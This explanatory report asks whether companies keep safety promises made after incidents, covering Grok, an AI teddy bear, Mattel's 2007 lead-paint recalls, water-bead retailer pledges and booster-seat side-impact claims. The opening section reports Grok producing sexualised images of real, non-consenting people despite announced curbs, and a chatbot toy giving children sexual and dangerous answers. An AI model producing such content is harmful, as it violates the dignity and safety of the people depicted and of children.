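# Do AI companies keep the safety promises they make after incidents?

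## What a post-incident promise is and how to tell whether it was kept

After a product hurts someone, or a test shows that it could, its maker often makes a post-incident promise, which is a commitment to a new safety measure that no law requires. Makers of toys, child car seats and social networks made such promises long before AI companies did, and their record helps in judging AI companies. Deciding whether a company kept its promise means answering several questions, and the answers often differ.

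In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and some children into sexualised images. On 14 January, amid a worldwide outcry, Musk's social network X announced restrictions. According to DW, X's safety team described "technological measures" to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, whether or not the user was paying. X also promised further blocks in places where such images are illegal, but did not list them.

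Nine journalists then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave it fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told it that the people shown had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's fuller version of the article, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives the counts. Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so refusing was technically possible.

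X could fairly say that it had acted, since the reporters found that Grok's public account, which the statement covered, no longer produced as many images as before. The chatbot, which people use out of public view, continued to produce them. A slow rollout might explain some of the first batch of results, because testing began on the day of the announcement, but it doesn't explain the second batch, two weeks later, as well. The fall from 82% to 67% may be a real improvement, or it may be due to chance, since there were so few prompts. Neither X nor xAI would tell the reporters what, if anything, had changed between the two batches. The British regulator was still investigating in May, according to Ofcom (2026), but its inquiry concerns X's legal duties rather than its promise.

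### Pledges, recalls and legal duties

A post-incident promise is a safety measure that a company announces in response to a specific harm or exposure, without a law requiring it. "Exposure" includes cases where a journalist or consumer group demonstrates a danger before anyone reports an injury.

Companies also make general pledges with no incident behind them, such as the eight White House Voluntary Commitments of 2023, which cover matters like reporting safety evaluations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later checked sixteen companies against them. General pledges are harder to check than post-incident promises because nothing in particular has gone wrong yet. After an incident, once the company says it has fixed the problem, somebody can run a retest by repeating the test that exposed it.

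Some pledges are made before an incident but take effect only if a warning sign appears. AI Lab Watch, a website that lists AI companies' commitments, recommends that companies commit to specific responses to specific warning signs, such as ceasing to deploy a model that has demonstrably tried to escape. It is probably better for a company to work out its response this way, before it is under pressure.

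A recall can look like a voluntary withdrawal, but it legally prevents the product from being sold. In November 2025 the toymaker FoloToy stopped selling Kumma, a teddy bear with a chatbot inside, after the consumer group PIRG reported that it gave children dangerous and sexual answers. FoloToy promised a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market* reports that the bear was back on sale after a week-long internal review. FoloToy could do this because it had withdrawn the bear by its own decision. Federal law forbids anyone to sell a recalled product, even if the recall was voluntary, according to *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), published by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). If FoloToy had agreed a recall with CPSC, neither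 the company nor any shop could legally have sold the recalled bears.

Legal duties apply whether or not a company announces anything. For example, according to CPSC guidance, a manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer of toys that learns of a possibly hazardous defect must report it to the agency within 24 hours, even if nobody has been hurt. A firm that is truly unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. A firm that fails to report risks substantial civil or criminal penalties. But the law bars the agency from publishing most of these reports unless the maker consents or the case reaches a formal stage such as a complaint or a settlement. The public therefore hears much more about what companies volunteer than about what they have had to disclose.

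### Five tests

A promise is *delivered* when the measure exists and has reached the users or products the company promised it for. It is *effective* when the measure, tested in realistic use, does what the company promised. Suppose that after a child is harmed, a video app company promises parents a setting that blocks messages from strangers. The setting appears in every child's account on the promised day, but a tester who switches it on in a child's account finds that strangers can still write through group chats. The company has delivered the promise, but the setting is not effective. If the company reports only the launch, its report is true but omits what parents most want to know, which is whether the setting works.

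*Verified* means that someone independent of the company has checked delivery or effect and published the result, whether good or bad. Reuters reporters verified the effect of X's curbs, and the result was bad. Companies sometimes report favourable checks themselves. FoloToy tells customers that PIRG retested Kumma after its updates and found it "better behaved". Such a report is a reason to read PIRG's own findings but can't replace them, because the company chooses which words to quote and a toy that has improved may still behave badly.

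A promise is *lasting* if the measure remains in force after attention has moved on, or after a change of product or owner. This is harder to judge for software than for physical goods, because a talking toy can get a new chatbot overnight without looking any different. AFP's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) reported that FoloToy's bear was on sale on the company's website in late November at its old price of $99. According to the site, the bear ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform of the Chinese company ByteDance. It had earlier used an OpenAI model, and tests of the bear with that model are weak evidence of how it behaves with a different one.

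Finally, a promise is *enforceable* if a regulator, a court or a contract partner can impose a consequence when the company breaks it. OpenAI, for example, cut off FoloToy's access to its models after the PIRG report, saying the toymaker had violated its policies. It could do so immediately, without a hearing. But FoloToy switched to Coze, which shows that such a sanction may have little effect when other suppliers are available.

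A promise can pass one of these tests without passing the others. For example, a filter may work well for years even though nobody could have compelled the company to keep it, and a company may be legally bound to a measure that no outsider has tried out.

### How wording decides what anyone can check

"We commit to strengthening our detection systems," O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government after a mass shooting by a person whose ChatGPT account the company had earlier banned. Almost any change to the software would satisfy that sentence, and no outsider could show that the company had broken it. An invented alternative shows what is missing:

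> By 30 June our system will detect at least nine in ten attempts by banned users to open a new account, within 24 hours of each attempt. An outside laboratory will test this twice a year for three years and publish the results.

The date lets readers check whether the measure was delivered, and the threshold lets them check whether it worked. The laboratory and its schedule provide a way to verify the results and to see how long the measure lasts. Wording alone cannot make a promise enforceable, but a precise statement is much easier to prove false.

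Real promises can come close to this. In May 2026, Ofcom accepted commitments from X about illegal terrorist and hate content in the United Kingdom. X promised to review reports within a mean of 24 hours, measured over three months, and to review at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It also promised to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. These commitments are a borderline case of a post-incident promise because they followed months of pressure from a regulator with statutory powers, but they are much more specific than a promise of "strengthening".

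But the targets cover only reports made through X's dedicated tool for illegal content in the UK, and X itself supplies the figures. The targets also allow long delays. If X reviewed 85% of reports in one hour each, the remaining 15% could wait more than six days on average and X would still meet both targets. And X promised to "review and assess" the material, not to take it down. Two of the campaigners whom Ofcom quotes in the same announcement welcomed new targets for "removal times" and "takedowns", so they may not get what they expected even if X meets every target.

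A company may have decent reasons to be vague. In the first days after an incident, its engineers may not know what will work, and publishing a detection threshold could help the people it is meant to catch avoid detection. The company can still set a date for saying more, and it can let an outsider test the system without publishing how it works. It can also say which of its statements are plans and which are commitments, a distinction that AI Lab Watch asks AI companies to draw. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* similarly concludes that future commitments need clear definitions and some means of public verification.

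### Who can act in the United States

Besides the CPSC, three kinds of American authority recur in these cases. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards for vehicles and their equipment, including child car seats. It does not test seats before they are sold. According to a 1999 NHTSA letter, each manufacturer certifies its own product, and the agency buys some seats afterwards and crash-tests them. If a seat fails, the maker must notify buyers and repair or replace it at its own expense. In another letter, NHTSA states that it does not "approve, endorse, or give assurances of compliance of any product", although a label may seem to suggest official approval.

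The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive when it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and a safety promise can be such a statement. The FTC can seek injunctions, restitution and sometimes civil penalties, and it monitors compliance with its orders. The Congressional Research Service cites a complaint against Facebook that ended in a $5 billion civil penalty.

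State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, have similar powers at the state level. Most state consumer laws make them the main enforcers, according to *Consumer Protection 101*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General. They may well be more likely than the FTC to act. Wayne Unger, a law professor quoted in the Irish Examiner on Grok, thought that xAI could face action from the FTC but that state action was more probable.

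Whether a promise is enforceable may also depend on who holds office when the company breaks it, because legal powers need people willing and able to use them. President Trump removed three CPSC commissioners in May 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026, as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026) reported. The commission had already regained a quorum on 8 September. Its acting chairman speaks of "unprecedented enforcement results", while former staff told Consumer Reports for *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* that they fear it is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. The Supreme Court has also ended FTC members' old protection from dismissal, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

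### Why companies promise

Reputation is the most visible motive for making a post-incident promise. When FoloToy put Kumma back on sale, it pointed out that it was the only one of the three start-ups in PIRG's report to have suspended sales, according to Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*. A wish to avoid regulation is harder to document, but the timing sometimes suggests it. Canada's justice minister had threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, and O'Leary's letter came soon afterwards. Lawsuits presumably matter too. A company facing a damages claim has an interest in showing that it has since made the product safer, but little interest in saying that the lawsuit was the reason.

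Companies may also make these promises out of real concern. The letter to Canada calls the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy", and there is no reason to think those words insincere. AI Lab Watch argues that a company that says publicly what it is doing becomes more likely to do it, and may prompt its competitors to follow. Outsiders can rarely separate these motives, and the five tests do not require them to. Motive may still suggest where to look. If a company made a promise mainly to get through a week of bad press, the most useful check is whether the measure is still in place a year later.

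### What the cases can and cannot show

The cases from toys, car seats, social networks and AI were chosen because journalists, consumer groups, courts or regulators had documented them. Their records let us follow a promise from the announcement to the result and see at which point it was kept or broken. The cases don't show how often companies keep their promises. A company that quietly does what it said seldom makes the news, so documented cases may include too many failures. But nobody retests most products of small or obscure firms, so their broken promises are missing too. It is not clear which of these distortions is larger.

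The same caution applies to figures within a single case. The Reuters reporters wrote their prompts to test whether Grok would cross a line, and 45 out of 55 is strong evidence that it would. The figure doesn't show how often ordinary users got such pictures, or how often AI companies' safety measures fail.

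## Toys: the lead paint recalls of 2007 and the water bead withdrawals of 2023

Toy companies and shops promised new safety measures after the lead paint scare of 2007 and the water bead scare of 2023. A federal rule followed within a year for lead paint and after more than two years for water beads. Comparing the rules with the promises helps show what the promises left out.

### How lead paint got past Mattel's checks

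On 2 August 2007 Fisher-Price, a subsidiary of the toymaker Mattel, recalled about 967,000 toys in the United States, including Sesame Street and Dora the Explorer toys, because their paint could contain too much lead, which is toxic to young children (CPSC, *Fisher-Price Recalls Licensed Character Toys Due to Lead Poisoning Hazard*, 2007). Worldwide the recall covered 1.5 million toys, all from one Chinese manufacturer that had used a pigment Mattel had not approved (FreightWaves, *Mattel recalls 1.5 million Chinese-made products for lead worries*). On 14 August Mattel recalled 19 million more products (Claims Journal, 2007). On 4 September it recalled about 675,000 Barbie accessories (CPSC, *Mattel Recalls Various Barbie Accessory Toys*, 2007), and Fisher-Price recalled about 8,900 musical toys.

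The Associated Press's *Mattel CEO Vows Safer Toys* put the total at more than 21 million recalled toys. Most were recalled for a separate fault, small magnets that could injure a child who swallowed them, so the total greatly overstates how many had lead paint.

Lead paint on toys had been illegal since 1978, and Mattel already had checks meant to keep it out. On 12 September, its chief executive, Robert Eckert, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that these checks had failed because some of Mattel's outside manufacturers had passed work to subcontractors without saying so, some had not given their subcontractors certified paint, and one had skipped a required paint test. Jerry Storch, head of the retailer Toys "R" Us, told the same hearing that the industry tested too rarely. Toymakers tested the first batch of a product and then only occasionally, and in the recent cases someone had apparently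 switched to bad paint between tests.

Eckert apologised and described a stricter system, which he said Mattel was already putting into effect.

| | Before the recalls | Promised in September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | Manufacturers buy from a certified supplier or test the paint | Manufacturers buy from a certified supplier and also test every batch |
| Finished toys | Mattel tests samples from the first production run, with some later retesting | Mattel's laboratories, or ones it has certified, test samples from every run |
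| Factories | Periodic audits of manufacturers | More frequent unannounced inspections, covering subcontractors too |

Subcontractors could no longer hand work on to anyone else, and factories had to store the paint for Mattel's toys separately.

Lead paint was already illegal, but these still count as post-incident promises because no law specified how Mattel had to keep it out of its toys. The promises were unusually specific. "Every batch" and "every production run" leave little room for interpretation, and testing every run makes it much harder to switch paint between tests. But outsiders had no way to check whether Mattel was doing what it said, because Mattel would choose the laboratories and Eckert did not offer to publish their results. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats complained in a statement that Mattel had made little effort to let committee staff in Hong Kong meet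 its investigators and quality control staff.

In October Mattel also recalled 55,500 Go Diego Go! boats for lead paint, 6abc's *More Mattel toys recalled* reported. Factories may have painted the boats before the new checks began, and a CPSC spokeswoman attributed the recalls to closer scrutiny, so this recall does not prove that the checks had failed.

### What Congress made compulsory

On 6 September 2007 the Toy Industry Association announced that it supported a federal requirement for safety testing and inspection, according to Consumer Reports. Toys "R" Us also wanted a federal law, rather than varying state laws. Industry support for such a rule makes sense, because a company that already tests carefully has little to lose when its cheaper rivals have to test as well.

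The recalls led to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. It passed the House by 424 votes to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*. President Bush signed it on 14 August 2008, exactly a year after Mattel's largest recall.

The Act cut the lead allowed in paint from 600 parts per million to 90. It also limited lead in the material of the toy, starting at 600 parts per million in February 2009 and falling to 300 that August and 100 in August 2011. Anyone who makes or imports a children's product must send samples to a laboratory that the CPSC has accepted, then issue a certificate, based on the results, that the product meets the rules. The maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations rose from under $2 million to $15 million. The Act also banned the sale of recalled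 products. Nancy Nord, the CPSC's acting chairman, had asked Congress for a similar ban in 2007.

Mattel promised to test every production run, which the law doesn't require. A maker must test a product before selling it and again after a material change, such as a new source of paint. Otherwise, CPSC rules generally require a test only once a year. If a subcontractor secretly changes the paint, the maker doesn't know it needs to retest, and the bad paint may go unnoticed for months. Testing every run guards against this better than the legal schedule does.

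### How a voluntary toy standard became law

ASTM International is a private body whose committees of manufacturers, laboratories, consumer advocates and officials write technical standards. Its toy standard, F963, covers mechanical, chemical and other hazards. The 2008 Act made most of the standard mandatory, and the CPSC has enforced it since 2009, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Toys* (2025).

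If Congress had simply copied one edition into law, the legal standard would soon have been out of date. The Act therefore sets a procedure for later editions:

1. ASTM revises F963 and notifies the CPSC.
2. The CPSC has 90 days to object that the revision does not improve safety.
3. If it objects, the old edition remains in force.
4. If it does not, the new edition becomes binding 180 days after ASTM's notice.

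An edition of the toy standard can therefore become law without a vote in Congress. ASTM approved the latest one on 1 August 2023, the CPSC published its adoption on 18 January 2024, and it took effect on 20 April.

This procedure keeps the law up to date with little effort, but it gives a private committee that includes manufacturers a large say in what the law requires. As a safeguard, the Act requires the CPSC to review the toy standard periodically and to write stricter rules where these would further reduce the risk of injury. For most other products, the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard if it works and companies widely follow it, but for toys it can set stricter rules even then.

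### Mattel's penalties and its own laboratories

In December 2008 Mattel agreed to pay 39 states $12 million and to meet stricter lead limits sooner than the Act required. In June 2009 it agreed with the CPSC to pay a federal civil penalty of $2.3 million for importing and selling toys that broke the lead paint ban. Both settlements were for toys it had already sold, not for breaking the promises it made in September 2007.

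A dispute followed over who should test Mattel's toys. The Act allows a manufacturer's own laboratory to do the required tests if the CPSC finds that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must shield its results from company pressure, tell the CPSC immediately if anyone tries to hide or influence them, and allow staff to report such pressure in confidence. In 2009 the CPSC accepted several of Mattel's laboratories on these terms. Critics objected that the company whose recalls had led to the law could now test its own toys, while smaller competitors had to pay outsiders.

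Parents have good reason to trust a result less when the maker employs the tester. But Eckert and Storch attributed the 2007 recalls to paint changing between tests and to Mattel not knowing who was doing the painting, not to falsified laboratory results. An independent laboratory that tested once a year would also have missed changes between tests, whereas a company laboratory near the factory can test every run quickly and cheaply. Whether that is worth the loss of independence depends on how well the laboratory is shielded from company pressure, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

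### The cost to small makers

Small makers complained instead about the cost of testing. A laboratory charges about the same to test a toy whether the maker sells fifty or a million. A woodworker who makes a few dozen each of many designs could owe more in fees than the toys would earn, even if the wood and paint were harmless. These makers had not caused the recalls, and several said the law would put them out of business while Mattel could easily absorb the cost.

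Congress granted some relief in August 2011. A maker with no more than $1 million in annual revenue from consumer products can register with the CPSC to avoid some third-party tests on any product made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer a year. The products must still meet the safety limits. The relief excludes the most serious hazards, so even the smallest maker needs an outside test for lead in paint and for small parts. This seems a sensible compromise, although a maker with few sales may still find those tests expensive.

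### Did toys become safer?

Recalls fell sharply after the law. Neltner (2007) told a Senate committee in October 2007 that there had been 62 lead recalls so far that year, covering more than 9.5 million items, compared with 43 in the previous three years combined. By the CPSC's count, toy recalls for all hazards then fell from 172 in fiscal year 2008 to 34 in 2011. The limits on lead became much stricter over the same period, which by itself should have increased the number of recalls.

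But the number of recalls also depends on how much testing is done. In late 2007 manufacturers and shops were retesting toys that were already on sale, and Storch expected more recalls as a result. Once they had removed the unsafe toys, recalls would probably have fallen even without a new law. Companies had also begun to change their practices before Congress acted. Toys "R" Us, for example, was moving to require a test certificate for every batch.

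The law probably made such practices more common. *Trouble in Toyland 2024*, PIRG's annual report on toy safety (Murray, 2024), credits the law and later standards with making most traditional toys safer. It also cites a 13% fall since 2017 in toy-related deaths and emergency-room injuries among children. That figure covers every kind of hazard and starts nine years after the law, so it is weak evidence about lead.

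Recall counts also miss many toys that foreign sellers mail directly to American homes. In fiscal year 2024 the CPSC and customs officers seized nearly 102,000 toys with unsafe levels of lead, according to Murray. The lead limits apply to these toys too, but the threat of a penalty does little to deter a seller with no American office or assets.

How well Mattel kept its own promise is harder to judge than how well the law worked. Mattel probably did deliver the new checks, since Congress, regulators and shops were all watching. But without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the checks were effective or whether Mattel was still testing every run five years later. No regulator could have forced Mattel to continue them. The duties that have lasted are those in the Act, which the CPSC can enforce.

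### Why water beads are dangerous

Water beads are small balls of absorbent plastic that swell in liquid, in some cases from 7 mm across to 50 mm. People use them in vases and plant pots, and sellers marketed them as "sensory" toys for children. A child who swallows one often comes to no harm. *Pediatric Water Bead Ingestion* describes 36 cases at one children's hospital, none with complications. But a bead can keep swelling in the small intestine until it causes a blockage. The article cites a review that found 43 such blockages and two deaths. The children in the review were mostly younger than those at the hospital, with a median age of 15 months.

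The CPSC estimates that American emergency departments treated 6,300 injuries from water beads between 2017 and 2022. The estimate comes from a sample of only 250 cases, and the margin of error puts the total between about 3,000 and 9,600. Murray gives a figure of about 6,000 for 2023 alone. The two figures are probably not comparable, because the CPSC's estimate leaves out rashes and injuries from toy guns that fire the beads, while its public guidance includes them.

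In July 2023, a ten-month-old girl in Wisconsin died after swallowing a water bead. That September, about 52,000 Chuckle & Roar activity kits sold only at Target were recalled, according to PIRG's *Water beads*. The recall covered only that kit. One day later, InvestigateTV found the same brand selling other water bead kits on Amazon, according to its report *Defective* (2024).

### What the retailers promised

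Consumer Reports investigated water beads that autumn and urged retailers to stop selling them. By December most of the large retailers had agreed to restrict sales, but Consumer Reports' *Amazon, Walmart, Target, Michaels and Other Companies Will Stop the Sale* shows how much their promises differed. Walmart agreed to stop selling beads marketed for children under nine, and Target agreed to stop selling those marketed for children aged 12 and under. Amazon and the craft chain Michaels agreed to stop selling beads marketed for children but didn't name an age. Etsy and AliExpress banned all water beads from their sites.

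Amazon's promise was the easiest to check. The company said it would remove any listing that showed children with water beads or used words such as "kid", "crafts" or "sensory play", and it gave sellers until 22 December to comply, according to KSL's *Amazon, Target and more will stop selling water beads marketed to kids*.

Except at Etsy and AliExpress, the promises covered only how sellers described the beads. A seller could comply by rewriting the listing, and many did. In January, Zurik (2024) reported in *Defective* that there were dozens of listings on the sites of companies that had made the promise, now with words like "floral" and "decoration" in their titles. Old customer reviews on the same pages still called the beads toys, and some included photographs of what appeared to be toddlers in paddling pools full of them. In November 2023, PIRG had bought a set from a listing that described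 it as "for Kids". A year later, Murray found the same product on Amazon, listed as a vase filler and wedding decoration. Murray points out that this was legal and did not seem to break Amazon's promise.

The new wording may help, since a parent looking for a toy is less likely to buy a vase filler. But a small child can swallow a decorative bead just as easily. Zurik's list of emergency cases includes a two-year-old who had swallowed beads marketed for flower arranging.

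### What later checks found

Some listings did break the promises. Testers for Consumer Reports' *Marketplace Safety by Design* (2026) checked four large shopping sites in 2025 and found water beads marketed for children on Amazon and Walmart, but none on Target. The listings came down after Consumer Reports told the companies about them. In Britain, the *Product Safety Report* from OPSS, the national product safety regulator, describes a water bead set with an inflatable pool and play accessories on sale through Amazon, which also removed that listing.

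These finds show that some prohibited listings got through, but the testers were looking for banned products and did not report what share of all water bead listings broke the rules. A few violations are perhaps inevitable when thousands of third-party sellers add products. It is more worrying that outsiders found the listings before the companies did, even though the companies could have found them with a search.

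After the 2025 check, Amazon promised to strengthen its process for keeping such products out. Consumer Reports gave Amazon no credit for this promise in its scores because stricter monitoring is hard to verify from outside. When testers looked again for banned products, they found padded crib bumpers, which federal law prohibits, on sale under slightly altered names. Amazon's new promise is also vaguer than its old one, which named the words that sellers could not use.

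The retailers introduced the policies they had promised, and sellers changed many listings as a result. Consumer groups and journalists could verify this easily because a shop's listings are public, unlike Mattel's paint tests. Two years later, Target still seemed to be following its policy, but some excluded beads were still being sold at Amazon and Walmart. Whether the promises prevented injuries is unknown, because the CPSC figures above end with 2023, when the promises were only just taking effect. No authority could have punished a retailer merely for selling legal beads that its own policy excluded.

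### The rule now in force

Water bead toys already had to meet a safety test in F963, but many dangerous beads could pass it. The tester soaks a bead until it is fully grown and then pushes it with a rod towards a hole 20 mm wide. ASTM's committee had based that width on the outlet of a toddler's stomach. According to the CPSC, beads usually leave the stomach before they are fully grown and get stuck where the small intestine meets the large one. The rod also tended to break the bead, which passed if the pieces went through the hole, even though the beads in real cases had stayed whole.

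In 2024 ASTM's committee drafted a version with a 12 mm hole. The CPSC judged this inadequate too, partly because the committee had based the width on a single case, a 13-month-old girl with a blockage from a bead probably about 13 mm across. Bills in Congress to restrict the beads had stalled in committee, but the 2008 Act already gave the CPSC the power to go beyond F963.

The CPSC proposed a 9 mm size limit for water beads in September 2024 and tightened it to 5 mm in the final rule, which took effect on 12 March 2026. The rule also limits acrylamide, a toxic chemical that some of the beads contain, and requires prominent warnings. The CPSC had announced its first recall of a water bead toy in December 2012, more than thirteen years before a rule specifically addressing the danger took effect.

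The rule goes further than the retailers' promises because it limits the size of the beads and binds every company that makes or imports them as toys. But like those promises, it doesn't cover beads sold for vases and other decorative uses, which remain legal at any size, according to Consumer Reports' *Federal water bead safety rule takes effect today*. A seller can't escape the rule just by changing a listing's title, since it covers anything a company designs, makes or markets as a plaything for children under 14. But if nothing else about the product or its listing suggests play, the CPSC may find it hard to show that it is a toy. Etsy and AliExpress avoided this problem by banning the beads outright.

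Enforcement against online sellers is also uncertain. When the CPSC warned the public in March 2024 about acrylamide in two brands of water beads sold on Amazon, neither Chinese seller had agreed to an acceptable recall and one had not replied, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *New Warning that Water Beads May Pose Risk of Toxicity to Children*. The CPSC may have more success with Amazon. In July 2024 it ruled that Amazon is legally a distributor of certain products that other companies sell on its site, and so must recall them when they are defective or break safety standards. Amazon asked the CPSC to suspend that decision, Murray reports.

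## Child car seats: "side impact tested" and the wait for a federal test

American makers of child car seats had no federal side-impact test to meet, unlike toymakers in 2007, who had a legal limit to test their paint against. A company that wanted to advertise side-impact testing had to devise its own test and decide what counted as a pass. At least two makers of booster seats chose standards that their products could hardly fail.

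### Boosters and side impacts

A car seat for a small child has its own harness. A booster seat usually has none and instead raises the child, by about 8 cm on average, so that the car's lap and shoulder belt fits properly. Boosters suit children who have outgrown a harnessed seat, but they protect smaller children less well. NHTSA's research found that three- and four-year-olds had a 27% higher risk of moderate to fatal injury in a booster than in a harnessed seat, according to *Booster Seat Manufacturers Give Parents Dangerous Advice* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy. For more than twenty years, federal authorities and doctors had advised parents not to use a booster until a child weighed at least 40 pounds (18 kg), but the federal standard let makers recommend boosters from 30 pounds, the average weight of a three-year-old.

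Among children up to 12, side impacts cause almost as many deaths and serious injuries as frontal crashes, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Child Restraint Systems* (2022). In a frontal crash, the front of the car crumples and absorbs much of the energy, but in a side impact, a child by the door has little more than that door for protection. The striking car first crushes the door inwards and then begins to push the whole car sideways. By then the child's seat is moving away from the striking car, but the door is still moving inwards and hits the child.

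### Evenflo's Big Kid seat

In February 2020 ProPublica published an investigation of the Big Kid, a booster seat that Evenflo advertised as "side impact tested" and, in the United States, as suitable for children from 30 pounds. Evenflo's own side-impact tests had thrown child-sized dummies far out of their shoulder belts. The company's top booster engineer admitted under oath that a child who moved like that could suffer catastrophic head, neck and spinal injuries, or die. Hagens Berman, one of the law firms that sued Evenflo, quotes this part of the investigation in *$3.5M Settlement Granted Final Approval and Settlement Class Certified* (2026).

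ProPublica also described a side-on crash that paralysed five-year-old Jillian Brown from the neck down while she was sitting in a Big Kid. She weighed 37 pounds, which met the minimum in Evenflo's American instructions but was below the minimum the experts advised.

Within a week of the article, the House subcommittee wrote to Evenflo, and two days later to six more makers: Artsana (which sells Chicco), Baby Trend, Britax, Dorel, Graco and KidsEmbrace. Its staff reviewed thousands of pages from the seven companies, including test procedures, results, videos and internal emails, and reported in December.

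Canada has banned the sale of boosters for children under 40 pounds since 1987. Evenflo sold the same seats there and in the United States. Canadian authorities recalled them in 2006, 2008 and 2012 because Evenflo had recommended them for lighter children. Evenflo then warned in capital letters on its Canadian packaging that ignoring the 40-pound minimum could lead to serious injury or death. It gave a similar warning in its American materials, but with a minimum of 30 pounds.

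In February 2012 Eric Dahle, the company's top booster engineer, urged his colleagues to adopt the 40-pound minimum in the United States too. He argued that the lower figure encouraged parents to move children out of harnessed seats early, since a booster was cheaper. In July he added that keeping the two countries' versions apart on the production line would cost $30,000. McKay Featherstone, the vice-president for marketing and product development, refused to approve the change, having already looked at it "numerous times".

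The subcommittee's staff concluded that Evenflo had put profit before safety. This is plausible because a lower minimum means more potential customers, but the emails they quote do not include Featherstone's reason. The emails do show that Evenflo knew about the Canadian rule, had heard the safety argument from its own engineer and kept the lower figure anyway.

### A test that no seat failed

Evenflo and Graco both tested their boosters by strapping a dummy into a seat on a bench, moving the bench sideways at about 20 miles per hour and stopping it quickly. Neither company's test had a door moving in towards the dummy, although that is how most of the serious injuries on the struck side happen. This matters more than the subcommittee's objection that the tests involved no impact. That objection is weak on its own, because laboratories often simulate a crash by stopping a moving sled, and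 NHTSA's frontal test for child seats also uses a sled.

The standard for passing was even weaker. Evenflo told the subcommittee that it checked whether the seat held together and whether the dummy stayed in the seat and belt. Evenflo's boosters passed every test. Graco tested for "occupant retention", which also means the dummy stays in. Neither company's standard covered injuries. The staff report shows dummies with their necks badly stretched and twisted in tests the companies counted as successful.

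If every seat passes a test, parents can't use the results to tell which seats are safe. Suppose half of all boosters protect children well in side impacts. If every booster passes, one that passed still has only a 50% chance of being good. If a stricter test passed 90% of the good boosters but only 20% of the bad ones, a booster that passed would have about an 82% chance of being good.

Evenflo and Graco had tested their boosters, so "side impact tested" was literally true, but a parent would reasonably take it to mean that someone had checked whether a child would be hurt. NHTSA told the subcommittee's staff in a private briefing that testing retention alone was not adequate, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Oversight Subcommittee Investigation Reveals Top Booster Seat Manufacturers Knowingly Misled American Consumers* (2020).

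Evenflo's other claims were more misleading. It said its test simulated the energy of the government's severe side-impact tests for cars. In one of those, a barrier weighing more than 3,000 pounds hits the side of a car at over 38 miles per hour. Evenflo also said its boosters met or exceeded "all applicable federal safety standards and Evenflo's side impact standards". No federal side-impact standard applied to boosters, so the only side-impact standards in that claim were Evenflo's own.

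KidsEmbrace went further and implied that it had tested all its products for side impacts. Its chief operating officer admitted to the subcommittee that the company had not tested any seat as a booster. It had tested only a seat that converts from a harnessed seat into a booster, and only with the harness in use.

The subcommittee's staff thought that these claims were probably deceptive practices under consumer law, and urged the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate.

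### Which makers changed their advice

By December 2020 the seven makers stood as follows:

| Maker | Minimum weight for boosters | What the staff criticised about side impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Evenflo | Raised from 30 to 40 pounds | Test checks only that the seat holds together and the dummy stays in |
| Graco | Raised from 30 to 40 pounds | Test checks only that the dummy stays in |
| KidsEmbrace | Still 30 pounds | Implied that it had tested boosters when it had not |
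| Artsana | Still 30 pounds, with signs of a change | No evidence that its "DuoGuard" feature protects children |
| Baby Trend | Still 30 pounds | No specific criticism |
| Britax | No specific criticism | No tests behind its claims of side-impact protection |
| Dorel | No specific criticism | No evidence that its "AirProtect" feature protects children |

Graco said on its website that it had raised the minimum "to continue to meet industry standards". It did not mention the investigation. NHTSA told the committee's staff that it had hoped the industry would adopt 40 pounds voluntarily. Five of the seven makers had not done so when Congress started asking questions, although the advice was about two decades old.

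Evenflo and Graco did raise the minimum weight, and the subcommittee's staff verified this from their websites and manuals. The change was not quite complete, since the staff also cited a buying guide on Evenflo's website that still described boosters as suitable from 30 pounds. Its effect is harder to tell, because a new label protects a child only if the parent reads and follows it, and families went on using seats with the old labels. The change was also unenforceable at that point, because federal law would have allowed either company to go back to 30 pounds.

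Neither company's new minimum weight addressed the side-impact claims. Either company could still label a booster with a 40-pound minimum "side impact tested" based on the same test.

### The lawsuits against Evenflo

Buyers filed several class actions against Evenflo between February and April 2020, according to Truth in Advertising's *Evenflo Big Kid Booster Seat*. They argued that Evenflo had misled them about its testing and about the seat's safety for children as light as 30 pounds, and that they would have paid less or bought something else if they had known the truth. They did not seek compensation for injuries.

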